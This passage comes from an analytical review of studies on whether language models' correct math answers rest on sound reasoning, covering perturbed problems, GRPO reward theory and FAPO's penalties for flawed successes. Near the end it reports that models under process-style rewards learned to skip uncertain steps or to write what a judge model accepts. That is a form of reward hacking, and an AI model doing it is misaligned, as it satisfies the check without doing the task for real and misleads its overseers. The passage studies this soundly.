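| Problems | Accuracy on the originals | Relative fall, strict score | Relative fall, loose score |
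|---|---|---|---|
| AMC 2023 | 62% | 48% | 15% |
| AIME 2024 | 28% | 59% | 16% |
| AIME 2025 | 16% | 73% | 14% |

Yao and colleagues emphasise the falls in the strict score and conclude that some training methods rely on superficial heuristics. But random error alone would lower the strict score, even if the new numbers made no difference. A model that has an 80% chance of solving each version will solve all five only 33% of the time (0.8⁵), a relative fall of 59%.

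The table fits this explanation quite well. As the models get less accurate, the fall under strict grading gets larger, while the fall under loose grading hardly changes. We would expect the larger strict fall if the models are just less reliable on harder problems. A fairer test would compare the strict score with the chance of solving the unaltered problem five times in a row.

The loose falls are better evidence of memorisation because averaging doesn't penalise inconsistency. But they are about the same size on AIME 2025. That is the newest set, and the one where Wu and colleagues couldn't get any Qwen or Llama model to complete a problem word for word. Memorised problems therefore can't easily explain the whole fall. Some versions may be harder than the originals, and the AIME 2025 averages are imprecise because the accuracies are so low.

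The size of the drop varies a lot between models. Oat-Zero-7B fell from 34.0% to 22.3% on AIME 2024 but only from 9.2% to 8.4% on AIME 2025, which would make sense if some of the 2024 problems were in its training data. Light-R1-7B fell only from 40.8% to 40.6% on AIME 2024, so it can't have relied much on recalling particular answers.

### Shortcuts that survive new numbers

A model can also pass this test without reasoning soundly. One problem is to find the acute angle between lines with slopes 2 and 1/3, which is 45 degrees. Yao and colleagues replaced the slopes with pairs such as 3 and 1/2 that give the same angle, so a model that had memorised "45" would get every version right.

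Trial and error can also work on the new versions of a problem. Another problem gives two positive numbers with y³ = x² and (y − x)² = 4y², and asks for x + y. If y = t² and x = t³, the second equation becomes (t − 1)² = 4, so t = 3 and the answer is 27 + 9 = 36. A model could find the same numbers by trying small squares and cubes, without showing that there were no others. The new versions replace the 4 with 9, 16, 25 or 36, which makes t equal to 4, 5, 6 or 7, so the same method would work on all of them.

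A model that tests a few cases and assumes the pattern continues would also reach the correct answer after many changes to a problem's numbers. Changing the numbers mostly tests whether the model recalled the answer, but the most common flaws in Yuan and colleagues' classification involve claims the model hasn't established.

### Changing the method

Huang and colleagues went further by also changing the method some problems require. Twelve PhD students with strong mathematical backgrounds took 279 of the hardest problems from MATH and wrote two new versions of each. The simple version can be solved in the same way as the original, while the hard version looks almost the same but needs a harder method. All the new versions have new answers, so recalling the original answer won't help.

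| Model | Original | Simple change | Hard change |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.6% | 31.5% | 10.0% |
| MetaMath-13B | 21.2% | 7.5% | 5.7% |

MetaMath-13B almost certainly memorised some of the problems. It solved 53 of the 164 from MATH's training set, but only 12 after a simple change to each. On the 115 from the test set, it solved 6 before the change and 9 after it. No other model in the table had so large a drop, and o1-mini did no worse after the change.

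The large drops on the hard versions are much more difficult to interpret. A student who solves a quadratic equation and then can't solve a quintic hasn't revealed a flaw in the first solution. The annotators made some problems harder by choosing numbers too large for trial and error. This would catch a model that relied on trial and error, but the changes also made the problems harder for a model that reasoned well.

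The errors are more informative, because models that recalled answers should often give the original answer to an altered problem. For 15 of the 18 models, this accounted for less than 10% of the errors on the hard versions. When Huang and colleagues read the responses, they found only one pair in which a model had written the same text for both problems, but many cases where a model applied the old method without checking whether it still worked. From 20 errors they inspected by hand, they estimate that this kind of memorisation caused 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. With samples this small, the true figures could be anywhere from about 20% to 60% for o1-mini and 10% to 50% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

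Showing models the original problem and its solution helped nearly all of them with the simple versions. On the hard versions, it corrected many wrong answers but made almost as many right ones wrong, so most models gained less than five points. The original problem's correct method can therefore mislead a model even when the model reads it in the prompt instead of recalling it.

Both studies grade only final answers, so their results don't show how many of the original solutions were flawed. A model might have used sound steps on an original problem and failed the altered one, or guessed both correctly. The studies do show that models sometimes depend on familiar numbers or methods. To link this to flawed steps, someone would have to read the solutions to the original problems and check whether models failed the altered versions more often when those solutions were flawed.

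### Does rewarding answers improve the steps?

Training experiments provide another test. An early study, *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), found that rewarding final answers was an efficient way to get correct answers, but getting correct steps required feedback on the steps or an approximation of that feedback.

Wen and colleagues argue that rewarding a model only for its final answers should still improve its reasoning, even though a flawed chain has some chance, which they call β, of reaching the correct answer. They analyse GRPO, a widely used form of reinforcement learning. The model writes a group of solutions to one problem, and each solution gets a reward of 1 if its answer is correct and 0 otherwise. The training algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each solution's reward and divides by the standard deviation of the group's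 rewards. It then makes solutions with a positive result more likely and those with a negative result less likely.

Let s be the share of chains that are sound, and α the chance that a sound chain ends in the correct answer. The average reward is

$$\mu = s\alpha + (1-s)\beta$$

and, before dividing by the standard deviation, the average results for sound and flawed chains are

$$\alpha - \mu = (1-s)(\alpha-\beta), \qquad \beta - \mu = -s(\alpha-\beta)$$

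Wen and colleagues assume that α is greater than β, which they call "logical coherence." Sound chains then average above zero and flawed chains below, from which Wen and colleagues conclude that s should keep rising.

The algebra is correct and the assumption is reasonable for most problems, but it treats all flawed chains as one group. Suppose 10 of a model's 100 attempts at a problem use a shortcut that nearly always works.

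| Attempts | Number | Correct answers | Average reward minus group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 20 | 20 | +0.64 |
| Shortcut | 10 | 9 | +0.54 |
| Other flawed attempts | 70 | 7 | −0.26 |

Flawed attempts succeed 16 times out of 80, so β is 0.2 and their average advantage is −0.16. The theorem's assumption holds easily, but training would still make the shortcut more common because it succeeds more often than the average attempt. The shortcut would become less common only once the average success rate passed 90%, and a shortcut that always worked would never have a negative advantage.

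Answer-only training should therefore remove random errors that make the answer wrong, but keep shortcuts that usually lead to the right one. The maze experiments by Valmeekam and colleagues show that correct answers with flawed reasoning can become more common under such training.

Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption may fail. During earlier training, a model may have learned a bias that happens to give the right answer, and the reward could then strengthen that bias. They suggest human feedback or guidance from other models' solutions as remedies.

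Their experiments give some support to the optimistic view. They trained Qwen2.5-32B on about 17,000 mathematics problems and used an 8-billion-parameter judge model to check the reasoning several times. Among correct answers, the share with sound reasoning rose from the start of training, on both easy and hard problems. In a separate comparison, a finished model trained by the same method had a clear advantage on the AIME when attempts counted only if the judge accepted their reasoning. The advantage was much less clear on MATH and AMC problems.

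After 180 training steps, the model answered most of the easy training problems correctly nearly every time, but the judge still found flaws in a substantial fraction of its solutions. GRPO can do little about those flaws because it compares each solution's reward with the group average. If every solution in a group has the correct answer, they all get the same reward, so GRPO doesn't favor the sound ones. The theorem excludes this case by assuming that rewards vary within the group.

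### Does the flawed share fall during training?

Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FAPO*, found less improvement. They used Qwen3-32B as the judge and found that, before training, 20% to 40% of correct answers from three models rested on flawed reasoning. They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on final answers alone. Its accuracy rose steadily, but the share of its correct answers with flawed reasoning stayed at about 30%.

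If the flawed share stays constant while accuracy rises, β must rise too. For example, with a flawed share of 30%, a model whose accuracy went from 20% to 60% would go from 6 flawed successes per 100 attempts to 18. Its flawed attempts would fall from 86 to 58, so β would rise from about 7% to 31%. The model would reason soundly more often, and it would also reach the correct answer more often when its reasoning was flawed.

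Judge error probably doesn't explain the 30%. Ding and colleagues tested the judge, Qwen3-32B, on correct-answer solutions from ProcessBench. It caught 91% of the flawed ones, and 85% of the solutions it flagged were flawed. If the test included all 1,700 correct-answer solutions, the judge wrongly flagged about 7% of the sound ones. Correcting for both error rates lowers the 30% to about 27%, assuming the judge does equally well on the new model's solutions.

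Smaller judges graded much more strictly. Qwen3-4B-Instruct flagged 98% of the flawed solutions, but only 69% of the solutions it flagged were flawed. Ding and colleagues found that such judges often flagged trivial matters like unsimplified fractions. With a judge like that, strict grading could account for nearly a third of the reported flaws.

They also observe that flawed successes make up the largest share of correct answers on problems the model rarely solves, and describe them as "stepping stones" that disappear as the model learns. But they inferred this by grouping problems by accuracy, and the flawed share would be lower on easier problems even if flawed successes were just as frequent. In the training run they did follow, the share didn't fall.

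It isn't clear why the two studies disagree. They used different models and judges, and the larger model may have had more sound solutions for the reward to strengthen. Their arguments are easier to reconcile. Ding and colleagues are right that a correct answer reached through flawed reasoning earns the same reward as a sound solution. But according to the theorem, flawed attempts also fail more often, and the failures outweigh the successes on average. Whether a particular flaw becomes more or less common depends on how often it succeeds compared with the model's other attempts.

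### What happens when flawed successes earn less?

Ding and colleagues trained a small judge model to detect flawed successes and changed the reward so that a sound solution earned 1, a flawed success 0 and a wrong answer −1. With these values, training encourages flawed successes at first and starts to discourage them once sound solutions outnumber wrong answers.

The table shows results for a 32-billion-parameter model. GPQA-Diamond is a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. The last two columns multiply the published accuracy by the flawed share the judge reported, so they are approximate.

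| Test | Reward | Accuracy | Flawed share | Sound, per 100 problems | Flawed but correct, per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Answers only | 38.9% | 15.5% | 32.9 | 6.0 |
| AIME 2024 | Flaws penalised | 42.4% | 7.1% | 39.4 | 3.0 |
| AIME 2025 | Answers only | 29.5% | 10.9% | 26.3 | 3.2 |
| AIME 2025 | Flaws penalised | 33.5% | 1.7% | 32.9 | 0.6 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Answers only | 51.0% | 45.7% | 27.7 | 23.3 |
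| GPQA-Diamond | Flaws penalised | 53.1% | 42.0% | 30.8 | 22.3 |

On the AIME, the number of correct answers the model reached through flawed reasoning fell by at least half, and its sound solutions increased by more than enough to make up for the loss. The model must therefore have been able to do better than the old reward had taught it to. This fits the idea that rewarding only final answers lets shortcuts persist, but it doesn't rule out strict grading as an explanation, since a model could avoid the penalty by writing out steps it used to skip.

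The judge's figures may also exaggerate the improvement. The small judge that set the reward was trained on Qwen3-32B's labels, and Qwen3-32B then measured the result, so the new model may partly have learned to write what Qwen3-32B accepts. People checked 20 correct answers per test from each model. Across the three tests, they found flaws in 4, 1 and 10 of the baseline's solutions and in 2, 0 and 7 of the new model's. The new model again had fewer flawed solutions, but differences this small could easily be due to chance.

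A model can satisfy a judge without reasoning better. Ding and colleagues tried a different reward, which scored each solution by the proportion of steps before its first error. The model learned to write only the steps it was confident about and skip the others, which produced more of the unexplained jumps that the researchers wanted to prevent.

On GPQA, by contrast, chance could explain most of the flawed successes. The baseline had 23.3 flawed successes in about 72 attempts without a sound solution, so β was about 32%, and picking one of four options at random would succeed 25% of the time. Chance would also explain why the penalty barely reduced the flawed successes. On AIME 2024, β was about 9%, which is far too high for blind guessing, but harmless slips, recall and shortcuts could all contribute to it.

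### Can the model fill the gaps?

If strict grading were the main explanation, a model should usually be able to supply what it left out. Some gaps are easy to fill. When Gemini and Claude claimed that the last digits of their number triangle repeat every 20 rows, proving it would have taken about one more line.

The strongest evidence against strict grading as a general explanation comes from Ren and colleagues' stricter prompts. These removed many credited hacks but produced few additional sound solutions, though the models were also free to decline. Many of those hacks were guessed formulas or answers, so the result is weaker evidence about ordinary skipped steps, where strict grading was already more plausible.

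### Which explanation fits which flaw?

| Flaw | Explanation that fits best | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Small slip that doesn't affect the answer | Random error | Longer solutions tend to contain more of them |
| Wrong date in a comparison of two people | Random error | Facts change between attempts while the answer stays the same |
| Unsupported choice among a few options | Chance | Success rates are close to those of guessing |
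| Missing routine step | Strict grading | A line or two is often enough to fill the gap |
| General claim based on a few cases | Repeatable shortcut, sometimes with strict grading | Models do this on many problems, and it often succeeds |
| False rule that suits contest problems | Shortcut closest to the neuro-symbolic kind | The rule gives correct answers until the problem changes |
| Unexplained jump to the answer | Recall or unwritten calculation | The answer is often among the model's guesses without working |

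Generalising from a few cases is hard to classify because its seriousness depends on the problem. When the model declared n² + n always even after three tests, its reasoning can be classed as a shortcut, because the method will fail on other problems, or as a gap, because the model could probably write the missing proof. Asking for the proof would help to decide which label fits a particular solution.

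Unexplained jumps remain the hardest cases to account for. Neither random error nor strict grading can explain why a model derives −827 and then writes 73. Yuan and colleagues' direct-answer probe gives some support to the idea that models recall the answer. But models also often keep the correct answer when an experimenter cuts their steps short, and unwritten calculation could explain that as well as recall does.
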